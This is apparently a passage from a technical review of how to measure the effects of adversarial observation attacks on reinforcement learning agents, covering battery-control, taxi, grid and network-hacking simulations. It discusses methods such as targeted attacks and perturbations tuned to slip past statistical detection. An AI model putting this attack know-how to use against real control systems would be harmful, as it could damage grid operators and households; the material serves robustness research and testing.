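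A certification rate of 100% is enough to show that an attack cannot change the outcome. The agent from Zhang and colleagues had a rate of 1.000 in Freeway, and it scored 30.0 without an attack, under the projected gradient attack and in the greedy worst case. When the rate is below 100%, the tester has to find out what outcomes the uncertified steps lead to.

Changed actions can also lead to a better result. Oikarinen and colleagues found that some attacks raised the reward, and explained that the agent's original actions were probably not the best available. This is plausible, but the increases they cite are weak evidence. In Freeway, one agent's score rose from 33.2 to 33.4, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' max-reward attacks are better evidence.

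### Changing almost every action can have little effect

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measured several outcomes of attacks on an agent that controls the battery of one house. The simulator, CityLearn, uses recorded weather and electricity demand from homes with solar panels in California. Every hour, the agent receives 31 numbers, including the temperature, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and decides how much to charge or discharge the battery. Each episode lasts a year.

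Broda-Milian (2024), in *The ART of CityLearn*, the thesis behind the study, gives the formulas for its three main indicators. With $E_h$ as the net electricity that the house takes from the grid in hour $h$, they are:

$$\text{consumption} = \sum_h \max(0, E_h)$$

$$\text{ramping} = \sum_h |E_h - E_{h-1}|$$

$$\text{daily peak} = \text{mean over days of the highest } E_h \text{ in the day}$$

A house that draws 2 kWh in each of four hours consumes 8 kWh, with a peak of 2 and no ramping. If it draws 4, 0, 4 and 0 instead, it still consumes 8 kWh, but the peak is 4 and the ramping is 12. Ramping makes it harder for the grid operator to match supply to demand.

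CityLearn divides each indicator by its value for the same house with no battery, so a result below 1 means the agent improved on that baseline. The weather and demand are recorded data, so the divisor is the same in every run and each indicator is still a function of a single history. If the divisor came from a second simulation with its own random events, the ratio would depend on two histories and would not fit the definition.

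The main victim was an agent trained with the PPO algorithm to choose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. Its reward each hour was minus the electricity drawn from the grid, so the consumption indicator is exactly its undiscounted return over the year with the sign reversed. The return does not include ramping or daily peaks, and neither could be added, because a reward in the CityLearn simulator can use only the current hour's observation.

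Two of the attacks were untargeted, meaning they looked for a small change to the readings that would make the agent choose any different action. For the third, which was targeted, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second agent with the reward reversed, so that it learned to maximise consumption. Each hour the second agent picked the most damaging action, and the attack searched for false readings that would make the victim choose it.

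| Attack on the 20-level agent | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, conjugate gradient method | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, minimum-change method | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Optimally targeted | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the agent's actions but raised consumption by only 3% to 6%. The targeted attack multiplied consumption by 3.7. Guo and colleagues' 2026 Freeway result is a later example of this gap between the share of actions an attack changes and its effect on the outcome.

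The minimum-change attack raised ramping by 22%, almost four times the percentage rise in consumption. A tester who looked only at the return would have missed most of that effect. However, Broda-Milian and colleagues rank consumption as the greatest risk to the grid, followed by daily peaks. They consider ramping unlikely to destabilise the grid unless consumption or peaks are also high.

The untargeted attacks did so little because the changed action was often close to the original. Charging the battery slightly more than it should, for example, has little effect on the electricity bill. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed a "bifurcated" attack that tries to turn charging into discharging and the reverse. They compared it with a direct attack on the 20-level agent and on an agent that was trained with the SAC algorithm and can choose any charging rate. Both attacks could change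 each reading by up to 0.05.

| Agent and attack | Hours with charging reversed | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-level, direct | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| 20-level, bifurcated | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| SAC, direct | 27% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| SAC, bifurcated | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

For each agent, all three indicators rise with the share of reversals, so reversals are a better guide to the damage than changed actions, but they do not determine it. The bifurcated attack on the 20-level agent and the direct attack on the SAC agent reversed about the same share of decisions, but the SAC agent ended with higher consumption and the 20-level agent with much higher ramping. Reversing 95.7% of the SAC agent's decisions produced far lower consumption than the targeted attack did on the 20-level agent. The targeted attack's ramping of 17.46 suggests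 it made the battery fill and empty rapidly. The consumption formula counts the electricity drawn each time and does not subtract what the house sends back.

### The most robust agent depends on the property

Broda-Milian and colleagues then reduced the attack until its false readings looked plausible, and tried it on three agents. They limited changes in most readings to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, left the time and solar generation unchanged, and prevented impossible values such as negative sunlight. The figures below show how much each indicator rose.

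| Agent | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 levels | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, any rate of charging | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, any rate of charging | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

They conclude that agents with a continuous range of actions are less robust, whichever algorithm trained them. The figures for consumption and daily peaks support this, but the SAC agent did slightly better than the 20-level agent on ramping. The SAC agent was less affected than the continuous PPO agent on consumption, but its daily peaks rose almost three times as much.

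Some of these differences may result from how the agents happened to be trained. The table doesn't show how much results varied across training runs, and the continuous PPO agent needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach similar consumption. The study also doesn't fully estimate outcome distributions. Each episode replays the same recorded year with little variation, so the figures describe how an attack changed one year at one house.

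The size of a shift also doesn't indicate the level from which it started. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained another 20-level agent alongside an adversary that learned to disturb its observations. Every attack they tried harmed this agent less than the ordinary one. But the specially trained agent used more electricity before any attack, and it still used more under the untargeted attack. A householder who cared only about the electricity bill would therefore be better off with the ordinary agent, despite its larger shift.

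### Telling false readings from real ones

The targeted attack would have been easy to notice, because it moved the temperature reading by several degrees every hour. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested the plausible-looking attack by comparing the readings the agent received over the year with the true readings from the same episode. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution.

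They needed to know how large the discrepancy between two sets of real readings could be. Comparing one month with another did not work, since winter readings differ from summer ones even without an attack. Splitting the year into odd and even hours also produced two sets that were distinguishable under the test. They finally divided each day's 24 hours at random into two groups of 12, and repeated this 100 times to get a range of normal values for the discrepancy.

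The attack on the SAC agent passed this test with a discrepancy below every value in the normal range, and it raised consumption by nearly 10%. The comparison is lenient in one respect, because each false reading stays close to the true reading for the same hour, whereas the two halves of a normal year contain different hours. For the 20-level agent, the only attack that passed raised consumption by 3%.

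The test gave a different result on the hour-to-hour changes in the readings, with a probability of 0% that the real and attacked sets came from the same distribution. Real temperatures change gradually, while the attack sets each false reading regardless of the previous one. Individual readings were harder to catch, because 97.6% of the hour-to-hour changes under attack were within the range of the real ones.

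An operator would have a harder task than Broda-Milian and colleagues did, because the operator would not have the true readings to compare against. Past readings are a poor substitute if the weather is unusual or the household has bought an electric car. The agent's own behaviour also affects later readings, since the battery's charge and the house's net consumption are among the 31 numbers it receives. An odd pattern in those two numbers might come from false data, or from true data about a battery that an attacker had already misdirected.

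## Exact probabilities for yes-or-no properties

When the environment is a known model with a finite number of states, a computer can calculate the probability of an outcome without running any episodes. Replaying one recorded year, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did, cannot show this probability. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses these calculations to measure the effects of attacks. It defines an attack's property impact as the absolute difference between the probability of an outcome with the attack and without it.

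### A taxi that runs out of fuel

One of their environments is a small grid on which a taxi collects passengers and drives them to their destinations. The state includes the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and destination, whether the passenger is aboard, and the number of finished jobs. The tank holds ten units of fuel, and one cell has a gas station. An episode ends when the taxi has finished two jobs or run out of fuel.

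A passenger would care whether the taxi runs out of fuel with someone aboard, but the reward hardly distinguishes this from running out with nobody aboard. At each step, the agent loses 21 points plus the distance to the destination if the taxi is carrying a passenger, or to the passenger if it isn't.

Gross and colleagues write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for how likely events are over time:

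$$P(\mathrm{F}\,(\text{empty} \wedge \text{pass}))$$

$\mathrm{F}$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and", so this is the probability that the taxi is at some point out of fuel with a passenger aboard. The logic also has $\mathrm{G}$ for "always", $\mathrm{U}$ for "until" and $\mathrm{F}_{\leq 100}$ for "within 100 steps". A proper PCTL statement compares the probability with a threshold, such as "at most 0.01". Asking for the probability itself is not formally part of the logic, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out, but it can be computed with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Such a program takes a model and a property and computes the property's probability.

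Once the taxi has a fixed policy, its state determines its action, and so the state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. A system like this is a Markov chain. Suppose the taxi has a passenger aboard, three units of fuel and two cells left to drive. Each attempt to move uses one unit and fails with probability 0.1, leaving the taxi where it was. Let $u(d, f)$ be the probability of running out before arrival with $d$ cells to go and $f$ units left. Then

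$$u(d, f) = 0.9\,u(d-1, f-1) + 0.1\,u(d, f-1)$$

where $u$ is 0 on arrival and 1 if the tank is empty before that. Working up from an empty tank gives $u(1,2) = 0.01$ and $u(2,2) = 0.19$, and therefore

$$u(2,3) = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.028$$

Suppose an attacker falsifies the position reading in the starting state only, so that the taxi sets off in the wrong direction. With probability 0.9 it ends up three cells away with two units of fuel and cannot arrive. With probability 0.1 the move fails, and the taxi is still two cells away with two units left. The probability of stranding the passenger becomes $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.919$, so the property impact is 0.891.

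In a larger model, the taxi can refuel and return to an earlier state, so the model checker has to solve the equations for all the states together.

### Computing the impact of an attack

Gross and colleagues worked with COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained agents to Storm. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give the initial state to the policy and record the action it chooses.
2. Add every state that this action might lead to, and repeat for each new state until no more appear. The result is the chain that the policy induces.
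3. Compute the property's probability $r$ in this chain.
4. Build the chain again, altering each state before the policy receives it. Compute the probability $r_{\text{adv}}$ in the new chain.
5. Take the absolute difference, $|r - r_{\text{adv}}|$.

The attack in step 4 is the fast gradient sign method, limited to one feature of the state, such as the fuel reading. The features are whole numbers, so a budget of 1 lets the attacker report one unit of fuel too many or too few. A tester can repeat the calculation for every feature to find the one where the attack has the largest impact. Gross and colleagues call an attack on that feature a property impact attack.

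For a yes-or-no property, this impact equals the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions. Let the probability of "yes" be $p$ without the attack and $q$ with it. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" both change by $|p - q|$, and no other event's probability can change, so this is the largest difference. Because a single probability determines the whole distribution, $|p - q|$ is nonzero whenever the distribution changes, unlike the change in the delivery agent's average return. A property with more than two values, such as minutes of delay, needs more than one probability to describe its distribution.

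The absolute difference doesn't show whether the attack raised or lowered the probability. An attack that raises the chance of a collision from 0.1 to 0.5 has an impact of 0.4, and so does one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. A tester should therefore report the probabilities with and without the attack.

Gross and colleagues overstate the method's advantage when they say that it can measure properties that rewards cannot express. The best achievable probability of reaching a goal equals the best undiscounted average return when reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a fact used in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026). For a fixed policy, the probability of reaching the goal also equals the average return. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues,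 2023) gives the order in which trains arrive as an example of a property that rewards cannot express. But if the reward is 1 when train 2 arrives and train 1 has not arrived before it, and 0 otherwise, the average return equals the probability of that order.

The logic is still more convenient, because a tester can check ten properties by writing ten formulas, without changing the agent's own reward. Gross and colleagues used the equivalence to check their method against an earlier one that estimates effects on reward from sampled episodes. They compared the two on a simplified version of Freeway in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for crossing the road. With both methods, the most influential pixels lay along the path of the chicken that the agent controls.

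### The worst attack within the budget

An impact of zero shows only that one attack failed. The fast gradient sign method tries a single false reading in each state, and another permitted reading might have had an impact. Gross and colleagues therefore also compute the largest impact an attacker could have by altering a given feature.

For each true state $s$, they show the policy every permitted reading, including the true one, and collect the actions it chooses in a set $\Omega(s)$. They then treat the attacker as a player who picks one action from this set in every state. For an "eventually" property, the highest probability the attacker can reach satisfies

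$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \Omega(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $V$ is 1 wherever the event has happened. (If several solutions exist, the smallest is the right one.) Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability.

Unlike Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy calculation, this one finds the true worst case. It also takes less computation than their exhaustive search because it stores one value per state instead of one per sequence of actions. One value per state is enough for "eventually" properties, since an attacker gains nothing by remembering how the agent reached its current state.

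Gross and colleagues use the result to define robustness. A policy is $(\epsilon, \alpha)$-robust for a property $\varphi$ if no attack within budget $\epsilon$ can shift the property's probability by more than $\alpha$:

$$|P^{*}(\varphi) - P(\varphi)| \leq \alpha$$

$P^{*}$ is the highest possible probability of the event if the attacker wants to cause it, and the lowest if the attacker wants to prevent it. The tester has to choose $\alpha$, which determines how large a shift is acceptable.

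The paper's example has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Without an attack, the agent never reaches state 2. The attack budget is 1, so in state 1 the attacker may report 0, 1 or 2, and the policy responds with $a$, $c$ or $b$ respectively. If the attacker reports 2, the agent takes $b$ instead of its usual $c$ and ends up in state 2. The highest probability of reaching state 2 under attack is therefore 1, and the worst-case impact is $|1 - 0| = 1$. The policy is not robust for any $\alpha$ below 1, even though the attacker has to falsify the reading in only one state. The diagram of the example gives the response to reading 1 as $c$ in one place and $a$ in another, but the attack depends only on the response to reading 2.

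### Results in four environments

Besides the taxi, Gross and colleagues tested an agent that avoids two moving obstacles, a controller that balances renewable and non-renewable electricity, and a stock trader. They compared the worst case with their one-feature attack and a baseline, the ordinary fast gradient sign method, which alters the whole observation. The table shows in brackets the feature that the one-feature attack and the worst-case calculation alter, followed by the budget.

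| Outcome | Probability, no attack | Highest probability | Worst-case impact | One-feature attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger (done, 1) | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger (done, 1) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger (fuel, 2) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel without a passenger (y-position, 2) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
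| Collision within 100 steps (obstacle position, 1) | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps (non-renewable output, 1) | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy (selling price, 1) | 0.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The collision and blackout rows contain an error. The worst-case impact should be the highest probability minus the unattacked one, which is 0.77 in both rows, but the rows list 0.86 and 0.95. The baseline's impact of 0.98 on blackouts is also impossible if the unattacked probability is 0.2, because the probability could then rise by at most 0.8. Misplaced decimal points are a likely explanation, since unattacked probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would fit all the other figures in these rows. The taxi and bankruptcy rows are consistent.

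The two fuel rows show that a powerful attack can fail to cause a particular outcome. The baseline had the same budget in both rows, so it was the same attack, and it made the taxi run out of fuel every time but never with a passenger aboard. The taxi can strand a passenger only if it first makes some correct decisions, including picking the passenger up, and the baseline disrupted those too. The attack that changed only the fuel reading stranded a passenger a quarter of the time, and an attacker who chose the best false reading in each state could do so every time.

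Someone who tested only the baseline would have concluded that the agents were safe from a taxi that drives forever, a stranded passenger and bankruptcy, which had worst-case probabilities of 0.44, 1.00 and 0.81. On collisions and blackouts, the baseline had about twice the impact of the one-feature attack or more. Gross and colleagues describe the two as having similar impacts, which is true mainly of the properties on which both scored 0 or both scored 1.

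The baseline exceeded the reported worst case on collisions and blackouts. This is possible because the worst case covers only attackers who alter the named feature, while the baseline alters every feature. A bound for attackers who can alter every feature would require much more computation. With ten features and a budget of 1, each state has up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ permitted readings, compared with three for a single feature.

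The model checker can establish that the taxi will drive forever without delivering its passenger by finding a group of states that the taxi never leaves and in which the passenger is always aboard. Running episodes could not have established this, because however long a test lasts, the taxi might still deliver its passenger afterwards. Because such a run has no final outcome to measure, a tester working with episodes would need a proxy, such as "no delivery within 1,000 steps".

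### Exact answers to the wrong formula

Two other taxi properties involve the gas station, and both had an impact of 1.00 under all three methods. Gross and colleagues describe one of them as the taxi driving to the station first and running out of fuel afterwards. With "station" standing for the station's cell, the printed formula is

$$((\text{jobs}{=}0 \;\mathrm{U}\; \text{station}) \;\mathrm{U}\; (\text{jobs}{=}0 \wedge \neg\text{station})) \;\mathrm{U}\; (\text{empty} \wedge \text{jobs}{=}0)$$

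where $\neg$ means "not". A taxi that never goes near the station also satisfies this formula. Until its fuel runs out, it is always away from the station with no job finished, and "until" allows its second condition to hold immediately. The 1.00 therefore shows that the taxi ran out of fuel before finishing a job, but not that it visited the station. The formula $\mathrm{F}(\text{station} \wedge \mathrm{F}(\text{empty} \wedge \text{jobs}{=}0))$ would require the visit.

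This may be only a misprint, and the software may have checked the intended property. But a tester can write a formula that doesn't express the intended property, and the resulting probability will look as precise as a correct one. Running a few episodes and checking by hand whether each one satisfies the property would catch many such errors.

### Training against one attack

Gross and colleagues also tried to protect the taxi by training it for 5,000 more episodes while attacking its "done" feature. Before this training, attacking that feature had made the taxi drive forever with a passenger in 19% of cases. Afterwards, the impact was 0 through that feature but 1 through every other feature. They conclude that training against one attack can make an agent less robust to others.

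An impact of 1 means the probability went from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Gross and colleagues' conclusion implies that the retrained taxi never got stuck without an attack, and that altering any of the other features made it get stuck every time. But the same impacts would appear if the retraining had gone wrong and the taxi always got stuck unless one of those features was attacked. Reporting the unattacked probability after retraining would have ruled this out. The result comes from one taxi and one round of retraining, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

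The 2023 study by Gross, Schmidl and colleagues does report the separate probabilities. It applies the method to groups of agents by treating each group as one agent that chooses a combined action. It also tests denoisers, which are networks that try to restore the true observation before the agent receives it. The three environments are a factory whose machines must finish jobs within a budget, a network shared by three trains, and a table where three agents share forks. In the last, the episode ends if two agents reach for the same fork or one starves.

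| Outcome | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory runs out of money | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Two machines work on the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Trains fail to arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fork-sharing ends in failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack made the factory 25 times as likely to run out of money, although the property impact is only 0.096. The denoisers undid the damage in the factory and on the trains. At the table, the denoiser caused the failure even without an attack. Someone who compared only the two attacked columns would have concluded that the denoiser merely failed to help.

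The denoisers' task was easy because they were trained and tested on the same type and size of attack. For the trains, the training set included 11 observed states, and the checker built chains of 8 to 13 states.

### Where exact calculation stops

The tester needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every possible next state. Designers of a board game or a simple simulator can write down such a model. For a car in traffic, the tester would have to estimate it, and the results would be exact only for the estimated model. The policy must also choose the same action every time it is in a given state. When a policy chooses at random, Gross, Schmidl and colleagues always take its most probable action, so they test a slightly different agent.

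Memory also limits which models can be checked. In the examples that come with *MC PIA*, the code for the 2022 experiments, the chain for a trained taxi agent has only 252 states. A larger version of the obstacle task has 1,077,628 states and about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm to handle on a machine with 8 GB of memory. The chain for one trained policy has 100,000 states, because it leaves out everything the policy never does, and Storm checked it in under three seconds. The worst-case calculation keeps several actions in each state, so it runs out of memory sooner than the calculation for a single attack.

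The numbers of states and transitions grow faster with groups of agents. The factory model has over 10 million states and 2 billion transitions. Although the chains for the trained machines have only about 9,000 to 12,000 states, each property took 1.4 to 2.3 hours to check. In the fork-sharing task, the method could handle 18 agents but not 19.

Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so a tester has to divide them into finitely many cells, and careless grouping can give wrong answers. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a small example in which the highest probability of reaching a certain state is 0.6. Merging two states changes the computed probability to 0.5, and merging three changes it to 1. Giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value can give valid upper and lower bounds, but not an exact answer.

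*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) applied a cautious approach of this kind to a simulated car that relies on camera images. Its grid model covered all the behaviour in the original system but had roughly five times as many transitions. The model still guaranteed safety with probability 0.9991 from some starting states. The study did not involve an attacker.

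Large observations, such as images, also make it impractical to list every permitted reading. Other methods can bound a neural network's outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), these bounds may be too loose to prove or disprove a property, and tightening them can take exponentially many checks. Some newer methods estimate the probability of an unsafe action instead, but only for single decisions.

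### Later uses of the method

More recent studies have applied the same calculation to faulty or missing information. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removed one feature at a time from the observations of an agent that chooses treatments in a simulated intensive care unit, and computed how much the patient's chance of survival fell. By a separate measure, the feature whose removal caused the largest fall was also the most important in 93.4% of states. *COOL-MC* (2026) coarsened a bridge-maintenance agent's observations and computed the effect on properties of its policy. A tester could use the same calculation for a broken sensor and for an attack, since only the rule for altering the observation differs.

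The 2022 robustness check by Gross and colleagues fixes the attacker's budget and computes the largest shift. The closest work to it, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026), instead fixes the lowest acceptable performance and computes how far the observations may deviate before the policy falls below it. The paper measures performance by total reward, but over a fixed number of steps, a reward of 1 for reaching a target would make this measure a probability.

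In this model, sensors are already imperfect, so each true state can produce several observations, each with its own probability. A number $\delta$ limits how far those probabilities may deviate from their normal values. Worst-case performance never improves as $\delta$ grows, so the algorithm can use binary search to find the largest $\delta$ at which the policy still passes. It computes the worst case for one value of $\delta$, then tries a larger value if the policy passes or a smaller one if it fails.

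Computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the attacker can change the deviation during an episode in response to past events. It can grow exponentially if the attacker must commit to one deviation for the whole episode, even though this attacker is weaker. The worst choice in one state then depends on its effects in all the others, so the algorithm cannot treat each moment separately. Kraske and colleagues solved problems with tens of thousands of states, which is still far too few for an agent that works from camera images.

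## Replaying episodes with and without an attack

Testers often have a simulator that can run episodes but no list of its states and probabilities, so they cannot calculate an attack's effect exactly. They can instead return to one moment in an episode, play it forward with and without the attack, and compare the endings. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) at the American non-profit MITRE built a testing method on this idea in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*. They took the term "property impact" from Gross and colleagues, but estimate the impact from simulated episodes.

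### From a logged episode to an attacked one

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent without an attack and log its states, actions and outcome properties.
2. Choose one logged step and change one component of the observation, meaning one number in the list the agent receives.
3. Show the agent the altered observation. If its action stays the same, or nearly the same, discard this attack.
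4. Otherwise, let the environment carry out the new action from the true state, and simulate the rest of the episode with no further attack.
5. Compare the properties at the end with those of the unattacked episode.

In step 3, if the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, any change of action counts. If its actions vary continuously, the tester sets a minimum distance between the old action and the new one. The fast gradient sign method is used here to change the observation so that it pushes the agent towards an action the attacker has picked. The attack still passes the filter if the agent takes an action that is neither its original one nor the attacker's choice.

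Discarding the other attacks saves a lot of simulation. It loses nothing if the agent has no memory, as in the MITRE experiments, because the same action from the same state leads to the same range of futures. If the agent has a memory, an attack can leave its current action unchanged but change a later one. Step 3 would discard an attack that worked only this way. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model, includes attacks on only the first half of an episode to test whether early false observations stay in the agent's memory and affect its decisions after the attack stops.

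### The impact of one attack

Bissey and colleagues write the value of the $i$-th property at the end of an attacked episode as

$$P_i(s_t, I_t, o_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent would normally observe at step $t$, and $o_t$ is what the attacker shows it instead. $I_t$ is everything else about the environment at step $t$, including the properties logged so far. Without an attack, the agent observes $s_t$, so the unattacked value is $P_i(s_t, I_t, s_t)$.

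An impact metric $D$ takes an attacked value $p'$ and an unattacked value $p$ and returns a number. The simplest is the difference:

$$D(p', p) = p' - p$$

This metric shows whether the attack raised or lowered the property, which Gross and colleagues' absolute difference does not. Another metric is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. It suits properties such as winning or losing. Two runs almost never match exactly on a continuous property, so in that case the metric is 1 only if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

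$D$ is a random variable because chance affects what happens after step $t$. If a hacking attempt can fail, the same attack from the same moment might leave three more computers standing in one replay and one fewer in the next. A tester therefore has to repeat the replay and estimate the average of $D$. With $m$ attacked results $p'_j$ and $n$ unattacked results $p_k$, Bissey and colleagues average over every combination:

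$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n} D(p'_j, p_k)$$

For the simple difference, this equals the average attacked value minus the average unattacked value, as it should. For the metric that records whether the values differ, it can mislead badly. Suppose an agent wins half its games without an attack, and consider three possible attacks:

| Effect of the attack | Share of games changed, same random draws | Average over all combinations | Total variation distance |
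|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every win becomes a loss and every loss a win | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every win becomes a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average over all combinations is 0.5 in every row, so it does not distinguish a harmless attack from one that makes the agent lose every game. It mostly reflects the fact that two unrelated games often end differently.

The other two columns differ because a paired difference compares the same game with and without the attack, whereas a distance between distributions compares the whole set of games. The paired difference varies from game to game. The distance is one fixed number, although estimates of it vary. It is zero in the second row because the attack reversed every result but left the share of wins at one half.

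### Keeping everything else the same

To make the paired comparison, the tester has to use the same random draws in both versions, usually by giving the simulator the same seed, the number from which it generates them. This also makes the estimated average more precise. If $X$ is the attacked value and $Y$ the unattacked one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

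If the outcomes with and without the attack each have a variance of 4 and the runs are unrelated, the difference has a variance of 8. A correlation of 0.8 reduces this to 1.6, so one fifth as many pairs give the same precision. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) demonstrates pairing on a simulated economy and finds no gain when the outcomes are uncorrelated. By the formula, a negative correlation would make pairing worse than using unrelated runs.

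Sharing a seed does not guarantee a strong correlation between the two runs. If the attacked agent makes one extra hacking attempt, that attempt uses up a random number, and every later event in its game gets a different number. A tester can avoid this by generating separate random numbers for each kind of event. Bissey and colleagues do not describe matching the random numbers between the two runs. Unmatched numbers make the estimate of the average difference less precise but do not bias it.

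An incomplete save can also make the two versions differ. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks on simulated robot arms and found that the simulator's standard snapshot left out the gripper's internal command, the camera image at the moment of saving, and some variables that control the scenery. Leaving out the gripper's command could change the robot's first action after restoring by 0.148 on a normalised scale, and leaving out the scenery variables could change a pixel by 198 out of 255 levels. A tester who relied on the snapshot might have blamed the attack for differences caused by restoring it.

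Wu and colleagues check each saved moment by restoring it and continuing with nothing changed. They use the moment only if the replay reproduces the original actions, final step and result. In Bissey and colleagues' notation, this checks whether the tester has saved all of $I_t$.

### CyberStrike

Bissey and colleagues tried their method on CyberStrike, a game they wrote themselves. The agent controls four blue hackers and tries to break into a network of eight red nodes, R0 to R7. It wins by hacking R0. Red nodes defend one another: R1 and R2 defend R0, R3 defends R2, R4 defends R3, and R5, R6 and R7 all defend R1. (One more link joins R6 and R7, but the paper's diagram caption and its configuration file give opposite directions for it.)

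If a hacker attacks a node that still has a defender, the defender strikes back and the agent loses that hacker for the rest of the episode. At the start, the agent does not know which nodes defend which, but one of its hackers can eavesdrop on a node to learn its defenders without risk. The best strategy is to eavesdrop first, hack the undefended nodes, and work up to R0.

The agent observes 100 numbers. Of these, 36 describe the hackers and nodes, and 64 record what the agent knows about the links, one for each ordered pair of red nodes. At each step the agent assigns each of the four hackers to one of the eight nodes or to none, which gives $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible actions.

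Bissey and colleagues trained agents with DQN and with A2C, another common algorithm, until they won 90% of their games. They then froze the policies and logged 10,000 steps of play, making 5% of the actions random. They measured wins, episode length, and the numbers of red nodes and blue hackers left at the end. The attacker is on the red side, so its goal is for more red nodes to survive.

### Which number to falsify, and when

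For one DQN agent, Bissey and colleagues ranked the components of the observation by how much attacking each one raised the final number of red nodes. Eight of the ten most damaging components describe links in the network, and they conclude from this that an attacker's best chance is to falsify the agent's picture of the network. The count is weak evidence for that conclusion, because 64 of the 100 components describe links, so ten picked at random would include eight or more of them about 23% of the time.

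The top component on the list is more persuasive. It records whether the agent has the information that R3 defends R2, which is one of only eight real links in the network. An agent that has lost this information may lose a hacker by attacking R2 while R3 still defends it, when it should have attacked R3 first.

The ranking appears to average only over attacks that changed the agent's action, since Bissey and colleagues simulated no others. An attacker would also want to know how often an attack changes the action. Suppose that falsifying one component changes the action in 2% of attempts and then saves three red nodes, while falsifying another changes it in 50% of attempts and then saves one. The first component would rank higher, even though falsifying it saves 0.06 nodes per attempt, compared with 0.5 for the second. A tester could correct for this without more simulation by counting each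 discarded attack as saving zero nodes.

Bissey and colleagues then tested the attack on the top component at different steps. At steps 0 and 1, it reduced the average number of surviving red nodes, so it helped the agent. From step 2 onwards, it raised that number, with the largest increases at steps 10 and 15. They take this to suggest that an attacker can do the most damage in the middle of a game.

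The paper doesn't explain why the early attacks backfire, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. It describes the component as showing either that R3 defends R2 or that the link is unknown. At step 0 the agent knows no links, so changing the component can only reveal this one. R3 really does defend R2, so the "false" observation would give the agent a true and useful fact.

The random actions in the log might also contribute. If the attacked continuations had no random actions, the unattacked games would contain mistakes that the attacked ones lacked, which would make attacks look less harmful, especially at the start of a game, when the most random actions remain. Bissey and colleagues do not say whether the continuations included random actions. Replaying the unattacked version from the same step, under the same rules as the attacked one, would remove this possible bias.

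The averages at later steps also come from a different set of games. Only games that last at least 15 steps count toward the average for step 15, and a game may last that long because the agent is already in trouble. A fair comparison of step 2 with step 15 would use only games that reached step 15.

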